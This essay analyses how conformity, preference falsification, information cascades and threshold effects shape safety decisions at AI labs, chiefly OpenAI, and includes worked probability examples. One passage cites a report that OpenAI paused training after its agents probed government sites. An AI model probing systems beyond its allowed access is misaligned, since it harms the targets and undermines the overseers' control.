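# Social pressure, cascades and reversals in safety decisions at AI labs

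## Which safety decisions are at stake, and who can press to change them

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their staff test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon, and someone then has to decide how to respond to the results. A safety decision is a choice to pause, delay, restrict or report something, or to remove someone, because of possible serious harm from AI. The people who lose money or time because of the decision, as some usually do, have reason to argue against it, and sometimes they are right.

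AI labs repeatedly face four kinds of safety decision: whether to pause a model's training, delay or restrict its release, escalate a concern, or remove an executive. OpenAI has faced all four and has published fairly detailed rules about who decides.

### OpenAI's chain of command

The main rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 policy on which model abilities call for which safeguards. Before a major release, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". The group's members are appointed for one-year terms by the same leadership they advise, which also picks the chair.

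OpenAI's board has authority over the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to reorganise in October 2025 to raise capital more easily. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He included slowing development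 among the things a lab can do alone.

Accounts differ on how much power the committee has. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on Christiano's appointment, says the committee makes the final decision on releases. The framework gives that decision to the chief executive and lets the board reverse it. The framework is older than the agreements with the two states, so the committee's powers may have grown since then.

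OpenAI's nonprofit board of 2023 also had formal control over a business with outside investors, but it had no safety committee and no agreements with state regulators to support it. That November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back within days, after Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who left (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*).

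All of these bodies depend on the staff who run the tests, and there is a dispute over whether one such team at OpenAI still exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Four kinds of decision

**Pausing training.** Staff control short pauses. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the burden of proof is on those who want to continue.

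The company as a whole decides on longer pauses. OpenAI paused training twice within three months in 2026 (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*) and resumed in October after tightening security (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). When it announced the first pause in August, OpenAI did not say which person or body had ordered it. Under the general rule, leadership can start or end such a pause, and the board can overrule either decision. The detailed procedure, however, covers releases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI was still drafting the rules.

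**Delaying or restricting a release.** The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones or narrower conditions of use. Many of these decisions are therefore about the terms of release, such as which users get access and under what monitoring. In *Path to Astra*, for instance, OpenAI rated its model Astra as the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards.

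The chief executive can overrule the group, and the board can overrule the chief executive. A decision to delay a model is easier to reverse than a decision to release it. The lab can end a delay at any time, but it can only partly withdraw a released model, because people have already used it. If the lab has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), it cannot withdraw the model at all. People who favour delay therefore have to keep winning the argument, because losing it once leads to a release that the lab can't fully undo.

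Governments influence safety decisions mostly by enforcing a lab's own commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy laws in California and the European Union, rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a lab violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

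**Escalating a concern.** Escalation means taking a concern to someone with more authority, inside or outside the company. Unlike the other decisions, this is one a person can make alone. Any OpenAI employee may report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework. Employees may also ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. An employee can withdraw an internal report, and a manager can decline to act on it, but nobody can take back what an employee has told a regulator or a journalist.

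**Removing an executive.** A chief executive can usually dismiss other executives, but only a board can dismiss the chief executive. Only the board, or the people who replace its members, can formally reverse that dismissal. Staff and investors have no vote on it. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in 2019, investors agreed in writing that the company's charter came before their financial stake. But investors can still withhold money and staff can leave, and a board has to consider what the company would be worth afterwards.

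Across the industry, it is often harder to tell who decides. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development. The documents also left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, so they offer little help to an employee who wants to know whom to persuade. The study measured only what companies had written down, and a lab may be stricter in practice than its framework requires.

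### Where the pressure comes from

Much of the pressure on these decisions comes from people with no formal role in them, and it can push towards caution as well as speed.

Colleagues are the nearest source of pressure. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition on slowing automated AI development. The figure comes from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed. When that many people sign, a colleague who has not may start to wonder what the others will think.

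Managers can put pressure on staff because they control jobs. The three researchers wrote that their dismissal, and how the company communicated it, had made former colleagues afraid to speak, though they acknowledged that there were other accounts of what happened. Whichever account is right, the remaining staff had to judge for themselves what was now safe to say.

Technology companies commonly grant employees shares that they earn, or vest, in instalments over several years. Anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. Suppose an engineer has a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years and finds a serious problem at the end of the first year. Resigning in protest would cost the engineer $3 million, and so might reporting the problem, if the report led to dismissal.

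An employee whose visa depends on the job can risk more by voicing doubts about a model than a colleague who has the same doubts. Under a rule that took effect in 2017, a worker in the United States on an H-1B visa who loses a job has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

Rivals put pressure on a lab's safety decisions by moving fast. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the change divided safety experts. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk against their competitors in this way, and warned that their standards could fall together as a result.

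People with no role in a company can put pressure on it through the press and social media, and so can people with a large stake in it. In November 2023, while OpenAI's board was being criticized, Vinod Khosla, the first venture capitalist to back the company, asked on X whether the board's meeting had been legal. He could have asked the directors privately, but by posting the question he also reached employees who were deciding which side to take.

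### What people want, what they say and what they know

A person's private preference is what they would choose if nobody could see the choice or punish them for it. Their public preference is what they say or vote for in front of others. The two may well be the same, and when a committee agrees quickly, its members may also agree in private.

People go along with others mainly to be accepted, which is called normative influence, or because the others seem to know better, which is called informational influence. A junior tester who drops an objection when the head of the team frowns may fear for her standing, or she may reason that the head has run this test for years and knows its flaws. In either case, the minutes will show an objection raised and withdrawn. A secret ballot would bring the objection back only if she had dropped it out of fear.

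Common knowledge is what everyone knows, knows that everyone knows, and so on. If five reviewers each read a worrying test result alone, all five know it, but none can be sure that the others do. If the chair reads the result aloud at a meeting, each reviewer knows that the rest have heard it and that the rest know this too. No one has learned anything new about the model, but a reviewer who would object only alongside others can now expect some of them to object too.

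### Correction or capitulation

A reversal occurs when the people who made a safety decision, or their successors, undo it. The term does not imply blame, because a group must be able to change its mind to correct its mistakes.

In a hypothetical case, a lab's release committee delays a model for six weeks because the model helped untrained people through a dangerous laboratory step in 12 of 40 trials. Three weeks later, the committee lifts the delay.

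In one version of the story, a tester discovers that the grading software counted harmless answers as dangerous. The corrected figure is 1 in 40, and a second team repeats the trials and gets the same result. Lifting the delay is then a correction, because the reason for it no longer exists.

In the other version the figure is still 12 in 40, but a rival has announced a launch date, the head of sales has written to every member of the committee, and two members are tired of being the ones who say no. The committee lifts the delay even though the evidence is the same as when it imposed it. That is a capitulation, even if the model turns out to do no harm. The vote and the press release may be the same in both versions.

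The test is whether the deciders have since learned something about the danger that would have changed their first decision. Finding an error in reasoning counts, and so does a new safeguard that works, because it changes the danger itself. The later sections apply this test to the reversals they describe.

A rival's launch puts pressure on a lab, but it can also be evidence about risk. If the rival's model already gives the same dangerous help to anyone who asks, holding back a second model protects fewer people. It matters whether anyone has checked that this is true. OpenAI's clause on rivals requires roughly that. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, publicly admit the change and stay more protective than the rival. Colleagues' opinions need the same care. Agreement among ten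 people that a model is safe is much stronger evidence if each has examined it than if nine are repeating the tenth.

The first decision needs testing too. If a committee ordered a pause only to calm angry staff, with no evidence of danger, then that decision itself gave way to pressure, and the committee can lift the pause without new evidence.

All this depends on a written record of the original reasons. OpenAI has committed to documenting the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of the group's recommendations. Outsiders often have less information. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, an observer cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a retreat.

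## Why people say in public what they do not think

The reasons people give on the record may not be their real ones. Suppose ten members of a release committee vote unanimously to end a delay in releasing a model. All ten may believe the model is safe. Four may doubt it but fear the consequences of objecting, or eight may doubt it, each thinking they are the only one. Or the first three speakers may have sounded confident, and the other seven stopped weighing the test results for themselves. Each case calls for a different remedy, so anyone who wants a better decision has to work out which one applies.

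### Kuran's sum

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misstating one's preferences in public to gain social rewards or avoid social punishment. He developed the idea to explain revolutions. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but 16 months later he had lost power. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that it would succeed, though afterwards people could easily list its causes. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that many Iranians had hidden their dislike of the regime while the opposition looked weak.

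In his model a person has a private preference, x, and chooses a public preference, y. Both run from 0 (keep the government) to 1 (replace it). The person picks the y that makes this sum largest:

V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R(y) is the rewards and punishments that other people give for taking position y. The reward for backing either side grows as more people publicly back it. N is the value of integrity. It is greatest when a person's public and private positions match, and shrinks as the gap between them grows. Someone whose private position is 0.9 therefore loses more by cheering the government than someone at 0.6, and will stop cheering sooner as the opposition grows. The same reasoning explains why the Shah's keenest supporters stayed with him longest.

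The formula leaves out how much the person cares which side wins. Kuran omitted this deliberately, because one citizen among millions has almost no influence on the outcome. His 1995 book brings it back. In a review of the book, The New Republic's *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein sets out its three considerations: the intrinsic value of the option, its effect on one's reputation, and the satisfaction of saying what one thinks. The intrinsic value matters more in a meeting than in a revolution. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, pointed out that members of small groups know their own speeches and votes may settle the matter. For a committee, then, it makes sense to multiply the intrinsic value by the chance that speaking up changes the decision:

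gain from objecting = (chance of changing the decision × value of the change) + social reward or penalty + value of speaking truly

Suppose a tester thinks her lab should delay a model, but in a meeting of ten, everyone who spoke before her has backed the release. On an arbitrary scale, she thinks a delay would be 40 points better than a release, and that her objection has a 10% chance of bringing about the delay, so the expected benefit of objecting is 4 points. Saying what she thinks is worth another 6 points to her, but objecting alone would lose her 15 points of standing with her manager and her team. Objecting therefore has a net value of −5 points, so she says she is happy to release.

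| Her situation | Outcome | Social | Truth | Total | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone in a meeting of ten | 4 | −15 | 6 | −5 | Backs the release |
| One colleague has already objected | 4 | −7 | 6 | +3 | Objects |
| Secret ballot of the ten | 4 | 0 | 6 | +10 | Votes to delay |
| Show of hands among thousands of staff | 0 | −15 | 6 | −9 | Backs the release |
| She holds the casting vote | 40 | −15 | 6 | +31 | Votes to delay |

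Her opinion of the model is the same in every row. The sum can also produce false caution. At a lab where colleagues admire worry, a tester who thinks a model is harmless may vote to delay it.

Fear of disapproval from friends can keep people from saying what they think, even without a threat from management. In the interview *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Mounk asked whether people respond to real punishments or just worry about how others will look at them at the next dinner party. Kuran answered that both matter, partly because nobody wants close friends to stigmatise them.

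The sum does not capture informational influence well. Rasmusen gives the example of diners in a Korean restaurant who let the person with the best judgement order for everyone. If nine competent colleagues favour release, the tester may reasonably conclude that a delay would be 5 points worse than a release rather than 40 points better. Her vote for release is then sincere, because she has changed her mind.

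### How far people bend when little is at stake

The penalty of 15 is invented, but psychologists have measured how often people conform when the only penalty is standing out among strangers. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) seated a student with six to eight others and asked each to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. People judging such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 students went along with the wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices, though about a quarter never did.

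Asch interviewed the students afterwards, and they gave very different reasons for their answers. Some had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Some took their disagreement as a sign of a personal defect and tried desperately to hide it. Many suspected the others of just following the first speaker, but went along anyway. Some of the students who held out had come to believe the majority was correct but felt obliged to report what they saw. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done it, so a committee member's later memory of having judged independently is weak evidence that they did.

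The majority's unanimity mattered more than its size. The students erred 3.6% of the time with one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, and larger majorities added little. A single partner who answered truthfully cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. Errors also fell, to 9%, when Asch had one person dissent by picking a line that was an even worse match than the majority's.

He also tested the effect of losing the ally. In one version, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and the students' errors jumped to about the level of people who had never had a partner. In another, the partner left the room, saying he had to meet the dean, and the errors rose less. If that holds in an office, an objector who publicly recants does more harm to the remaining objectors than one who leaves. But leaving for a meeting is very different from resigning.

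Later experiments confirmed Asch's effect but found it somewhat smaller. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 experiments with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, people gave the majority's wrong answer 29% of the time, or 25% in the closest copies of Asch's design. Conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and was higher in countries that put more weight on the group than on the individual.

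Paying people for correct answers makes them less likely to follow a wrong group on easy questions, but some still do. For *The power of social influence* (2023), Franzen and Mader seated each of 210 participants at the University of Bern with five confederates. When the group was wrong, participants who received only a flat fee erred 33% of the time, while those who also earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer erred 25% of the time.

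The same participants then answered five political questions aloud, after the confederates had all said yes or all said no. When the group favoured more power for trade unions, 72% of participants agreed, against 29% when the group opposed it. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. Nobody answered without hearing the confederates first, so this gap measures the difference between two groups pushed in opposite directions and is not directly comparable with the error rate in the line-judging task. The results show that people conform on matters of opinion as well as fact, though the questions were mild and the students may rarely have thought about them.

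### From lines to dangerous models

A lab's safety reviewers judge evidence that is harder to read than the lines on a card that these participants saw. Bond and Smith found that people in the American experiments conformed more when the right answer was less obvious, and less when the majority were outsiders. If reviewers follow the same pattern, they would yield most readily to their own teammates on the results that are hardest to interpret.

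Raising the stakes may not reduce conformity on hard questions. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues, in which 90 people identified suspects alongside two confederates who were always wrong. A possible $20 prize for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was difficult. Someone who badly wants to be right but cannot tell the answer has good reason to look at what others say. Other studies of incentives, several of them small, have produced conflicting results.

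None of these experiments put a career at risk. An engineer with millions of dollars in unvested shares, or a visa that depends on the job, has far more to lose than a student who will never see the group again, and this should make silence more common. But Asch's participants could not argue, whereas a reviewer can ask colleagues why they think a model is safe, rerun the test and consult someone outside the room. Reviewers also defer to people who know the subject, while Asch's confederates gave wrong answers by design. So the laboratory rates of 25 to 37% can't serve as an estimate of how many people on a release committee are hiding their views. The experiments do show that people conform even without a threat, and that one visible dissenter can make others more willing to disagree.

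### When most people think they are alone

People who hide their views mislead their colleagues as well as their managers. If enough people do this, the result is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a view but believe that most others hold it.

In the standard example, a 1993 study by the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, Princeton students said they were less comfortable with campus drinking habits than the average student was. They could not all have been right, because the average student's comfort is the average of their own answers. Over one term, the men's private attitudes drifted towards the norm they had imagined, which suggests that a mistaken belief about others can become true if nobody corrects it.

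In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) tested whether students would drink less after learning that they misjudge one another's comfort with alcohol. Some new students discussed this misjudgement, while others discussed how an individual makes decisions in a drinking situation. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second.

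In a larger test in Saudi Arabia, *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that the vast majority of young married men privately supported women working outside the home, but substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed. The researchers then told a random selection of the men how the others had privately answered. According to the 2018 working-paper version, men could sign their wives up for a job-matching service, though this meant giving something up, and those who had learned the true figures were more willing to do it. Four months later, their wives were more likely than the other men's wives to have sought work outside the home and gone to an interview. In a separate recruitment experiment, women who learned how widespread this support was became more likely to switch from a temporary job done at home to a better-paid one outside it.

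Learning about other men's views, without learning anything new about women's work, was enough to change what some of the men's families did. This is strong evidence that false beliefs about others can keep people from making a choice they privately favour, but it covers only one question in one country. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, also found that people underestimated support for women's employment, but found markedly different patterns on three questions about the effect on the family. Misperceptions could also differ between questions at a lab. Staff might underestimate how many colleagues favour stricter testing but correctly judge how many favour stopping a training run.

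Correcting people's beliefs about their colleagues also emboldens them only if more colleagues agree with them than they thought. If staff who privately want a delay think that 30% of the lab wants one, publishing the true figure will embolden them if it is 70% but leave them feeling more isolated if it is 10%.

### The case that staff mean what they say

When colleagues don't voice a worried employee's concerns, the simpler explanation is that they mean what they say. But because people sometimes hide their views, the employee may assume that quiet colleagues secretly agree. No public statement could disprove this, since any denial might also be false.

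Hiring and resignations alone can produce near-unanimity. Suppose that of 1,000 qualified researchers, 400 think AI development should slow down and 600 do not. If a quarter of the worried group and three quarters of the rest take jobs at a lab, it has 100 worried staff and 450 others. If half of the worried staff and a fifth of the others then leave within a few years, 50 of the remaining 410 staff are worried. That is about 12%, down from 40% of the original pool, although nobody has hidden an opinion or lost a job for expressing one.

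Money can shape what people believe as well as what they say. An engineer whose shares will be worth millions if the company does well has a reason to find reassuring arguments persuasive and to scrutinize alarming ones more closely. The engineer may not notice doing this, and would give the same answer in a secret ballot. Some staff also argue, regardless of their shares, that if their lab slowed down or went bankrupt, a less careful rival would take its place. They may sincerely believe this even if it is wrong or convenient for them.

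Private opinion can also move towards public opinion. According to Sunstein's review in The New Republic, Kuran thinks people find it distressing to believe something that everyone around them considers stupid or offensive, and that some change the belief to relieve the distress. Over time, an argument that nobody voices may no longer occur to anyone. A team that once kept quiet about its doubts could lose them this way, and an anonymous survey would then find agreement that was sincere but had resulted from earlier pressure.

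Sunstein objects to the idea that the private view is the true one. Private preferences also come from family, friends and the surrounding culture, and a person may be ashamed of them. An engineer may privately want the bonus that comes with an early launch but argue in public for a delay because she thinks it is right. It would be odd to call her public position false, since it is the one she would endorse on reflection.

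There is little public evidence on how many lab staff share their leaders' stated fears. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed the 2026 petition on slowing automated AI development were willing to support it publicly, though a few may have signed to please friends. The other employees' views are unknown. Accounts from inside are anecdotal. One OpenAI employee wrote in an online discussion that most staff had no strong beliefs about where the technology was heading, and considered this normal because for most people a job is just a job. The same employee said that many people who fear extinction refuse to join the company, and that others leave because of the stress. A former OpenAI researcher recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly, even at a time when they did not much mind whether they stayed. The employee's account is consistent with selection and the researcher's with preference falsification,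 and both could be happening in a company with thousands of staff.

### Telling the explanations apart

A group's agreement can also come from an information cascade, a series of choices in which each person rationally follows the people who chose earlier and ignores their own evidence. Nobody in a cascade is lying, since each member believes the group is probably right. But their agreement is based on much less evidence than the size of the group suggests, because most members added none of their own.

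Three changes help to separate the explanations: making answers anonymous, publishing the true distribution of views, and having everyone share their private evidence. Bond and Smith expected people to conform less when the majority could not hear their answers, but found no significant difference. Only 14 of the 133 experiments they reviewed hid answers from the majority, and the experimenter still saw them. Still, the result suggests that people may conform even in an anonymous survey, either because they sincerely follow the group or because they doubt that the survey is anonymous.

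The explanations can also overlap. Pluralistic ignorance usually involves some falsification, but falsification does not require ignorance. For example, ten engineers may know that they all dislike a plan and still stay silent because the manager who proposed it decides their pay. The table gives the prediction for each explanation on its own, assuming that staff trust the anonymity and believe the published figures.

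| Explanation | If answers become anonymous | If the true distribution of views is published | If people share their private evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere agreement | Answers stay the same. | Little changes, because the figures match what people say openly. | Views change only if the evidence is new and strong. |
| Preference falsification | Hidden disagreement appears. | Some people speak up if they have more allies than they thought. Those who fear a manager stay silent. | Private views may change, but public ones change little while the penalty remains. |
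| Pluralistic ignorance | Most people reject the apparent consensus, and most still guess that others accept it. | Public positions move quickly towards private ones. | Little changes, unless the discussion also reveals what others think. |
| Information cascade | Answers stay mostly the same, because people believe the group is right. | Little changes, because people already hold the view they state. | Views move towards what the combined evidence supports, which may or may not be the original choice. |

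## How one person's choice changes the next

When reviewers give their verdicts in turn, the later ones hear what the earlier ones said. This can lead the whole group to the wrong answer, even if every member wants the right one and nobody fears a manager. Economists explained how in two papers published in 1992.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagined 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is the better one, and each has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B, but the person with the tip for A chooses first. The second person sees the first go into A and infers that the first tip favoured A. It cancels out her own tip for B, which leaves her with the initial 51% chance that A is better, so she goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her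 tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons the same way. All 100 eat at A, although the tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

This is an information cascade. The second diner acts reasonably, but by following the first she hides her tip from the 98 people behind her. If she had acted on it, the third diner would have gone to B, and so would everyone after that. Banerjee concluded that a group may do better if its first few members cannot see one another's choices.

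### Nine reviewers and one model

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyses a version in which both answers start out equally likely, which fits a safety review. Suppose reviewers judge in turn whether a new AI model is safe or dangerous. Each reviewer has run her own test, which gives the right answer 70% of the time. She knows the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she flips a coin.

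Reviewer 1 reports what her test found. Reviewer 2 agrees if her own test points the same way. If it points the other way, the two tests cancel out and she flips the coin. Suppose both say "safe", but Reviewer 3's test found danger. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, tells her to compare how likely two "safe" verdicts would be in each case:

If the model is safe: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595

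If the model is dangerous: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195

The first number in each line is the chance that Reviewer 1's test says "safe". The bracket is the chance that Reviewer 2 then says "safe" too, either because of her test or because of the coin. Dividing one result by the other gives odds of 3.05 to 1 that the model is safe. Reviewer 3 must then count her own test, which finds danger in 30% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones:

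3.05 × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 1.31

Odds of 1.31 to 1 mean a 57% chance that the model is safe, so reviewer 3 says "safe" even though her own test found danger. She would have said the same if it had found none. Reviewer 4 knows this, so he or she learns nothing from her verdict and faces the same calculation, as does every later reviewer.

The first two verdicts start a cascade 79% of the time (0.595 + 0.195). Otherwise the two reviewers disagree, their evidence cancels out, and Reviewer 3 decides as if she were first. After eight reviewers, the chance that no cascade has begun is only 0.2%. Of the cascades that begin, 24.7% (0.195 ÷ 0.79) settle on the wrong answer.

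A single reviewer would be wrong 30% of the time, so the others in the queue improve accuracy very little. If nine reviewers instead vote without hearing one another and the majority decides, they are wrong only when at least five of their tests mislead them, which happens 9.9% of the time. Even three independent votes are more accurate than a queue of any length.

| How often each test is right | One reviewer errs | A long queue errs | Three independent votes err | Nine independent votes err |
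|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 36.8% | 35.2% | 26.7% |
| 70% | 30% | 24.7% | 21.6% | 9.9% |
| 80% | 20% | 14.3% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 10% | 6.0% | 2.8% | 0.1% |

The two voting columns assume that the tests go wrong independently. If all nine reviewers rely on the same faulty grading software, they will make the same mistakes, and a secret ballot won't prevent that.

The sums also treat approving a dangerous model and blocking a safe one as equally bad mistakes. If the reviewers settle every tie by objecting, and their tests are right 70% of the time, they approve a dangerous model 11% of the time instead of 25%, but they block a safe model 38% of the time. A single objection from Reviewer 1 now starts a cascade, because Reviewer 2 will object whatever her test found. If half of all models are dangerous, the overall error rate stays at 24.7%, because the group still ignores most of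 its evidence.

A group can also do worse when its best judge goes first. Suppose Reviewer 1 is the head of testing, and everyone knows her tests are right 71% of the time. Reviewer 2, whose tests are right 70% of the time, defers to her. Everyone else does too, so the whole group is wrong 29% of the time. If the head's tests were right only 69% of the time, Reviewer 2 would trust his own result. Reviewer 3 would then have two independent verdicts to combine with her own test, and Reviewer 3 would be wrong only 22% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore suggested that the best-informed people should ideally decide last, though they doubted that this order would arise by itself.

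### What one public test result does

A cascade rests on the evidence of the one or two people who started it, however many join later. Suppose 100 reviewers in a row have called the model safe, and the lab then shows everyone one more result that points to danger, from a test that, like theirs, is right 70% of the time. The odds that the model is safe fall from 3.05 to 1 to 1.31 to 1. If Reviewer 101's own test also found danger, she puts the chance that the model is safe at 36% and objects. If it found none, she puts the chance at 75% and approves. Her verdict depends on her own test again, so the people after her can learn from her verdict.

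Even a public test less reliable than any one reviewer's evidence would have been enough. By the same arithmetic, it would only need to be right just over 57% of the time to make Reviewer 101 use her own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved more generally that public information weaker than one person's private evidence can break a cascade of any length.

Breaking a cascade only gets people weighing the evidence again, and the choice they were copying may have been right. But repeated public evidence makes the group more likely to end up right. In one of the paper's calculations, 1,000 people choose in turn, and each person's evidence is right 75% of the time. Without public evidence, the group ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one public result per 1,000 people, and to 98% with ten. A weak result announced before anyone has chosen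 can still leave some people worse off, because it may lead the first few to ignore their own evidence, as the slight lean towards restaurant A did.

Conformity is harder to reverse when it comes from fear than when it comes from a lack of evidence, because one modest test result doesn't make it any less socially risky to object. A group that changes its mind after such a result was probably short of evidence, not afraid, so the change can be a correction even if it looks like panic.

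### People trust their own evidence more than they should

Anderson and Holt tested the theory with two urns in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Participants guessed in turn which urn the experimenters were using. Each saw one private draw, heard the earlier guesses, and earned money for a correct guess. Cascades formed in most rounds where the theory predicted them.

But people did not follow the theory completely. In this experiment, six people guessed in each round, and their draws pointed to the correct urn two times in three. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports that participants whose own draw contradicted a cascade went against it more than 25% of the time. Nearly 5% of those whose draw agreed with the cascade also went against it, which makes no sense under the theory.

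Goeree and colleagues then ran the experiment with queues of 20 or 40 people. Under the theory, a cascade should form in practically every queue that long and never break. Cascades formed in all 322 queues, but in 297 of them at least one person later broke the cascade by choosing the other urn. In 84% of these breaks, the person's own draw favoured that urn, so a break was good evidence that something was wrong. Groups often formed another cascade afterwards, and when it favoured a different urn from the previous one, the change was usually from wrong to right.

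Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 analysis of 13 such experiments found that, on average, participants abandoned their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. A rational player would do so whenever those odds were above even. The odds that Reviewer 3's evidence was wrong were 1.31 to 1, so a typical participant in her place would have said "dangerous", which would have helped the reviewers after her.

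The 24.7% figure therefore applies to perfectly rational reviewers who cannot discuss their evidence, and real reviewers may do better because they are stubborn. But these participants earned money for accuracy and had no manager to offend. In a lab where objecting can hurt a person's standing, the stubborn people who would have broken a mistaken cascade have a reason to keep quiet. Even a small penalty for dissent could do a lot of damage, because the group would lose the few verdicts that still carried information.

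### A hundred employees and one letter

In a cascade, people copy others because they are unsure what is true. Employees may also know what they want but wait for others to act because acting together is safer. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. The tester in the earlier example has a threshold of one, because she would back a release if she were alone but object once one colleague had. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for going on strike than tenured ones.

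Suppose 100 employees are deciding whether to sign an open letter asking their lab to delay a model. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must sign before they will. One employee has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The employee with threshold 0 signs first, which is enough for the employee with threshold 1. Those two signatures are enough for the employee with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have signed.

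The outcome changes if a new mortgage raises one employee's threshold from 1 to 2. The first employee still signs, but everyone else needs to see at least two names, so the letter stops at one signature. The other 99 people's thresholds are unchanged, and the average has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Granovetter used a riot as his example and imagined newspapers describing a crowd of radicals in one outcome and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other. Similarly, nearly everyone at OpenAI signed a letter in November 2023, but we can't tell from the signatures how many people would have signed it unprompted. We also can't conclude from a letter with one name that no one else shared the author's view.

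The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by day t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or less. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

If 60% of staff have signed by Tuesday, Wednesday's total is the share whose thresholds are 60% or lower. The total stops changing when it equals the share of staff whose thresholds are at or below it.

The spread of thresholds can matter as much as the average. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. Under the rule above, the movement stops at about four people if the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12, but everybody joins if it is 13. No manager or organiser could measure staff opinion precisely enough to tell the two groups apart.

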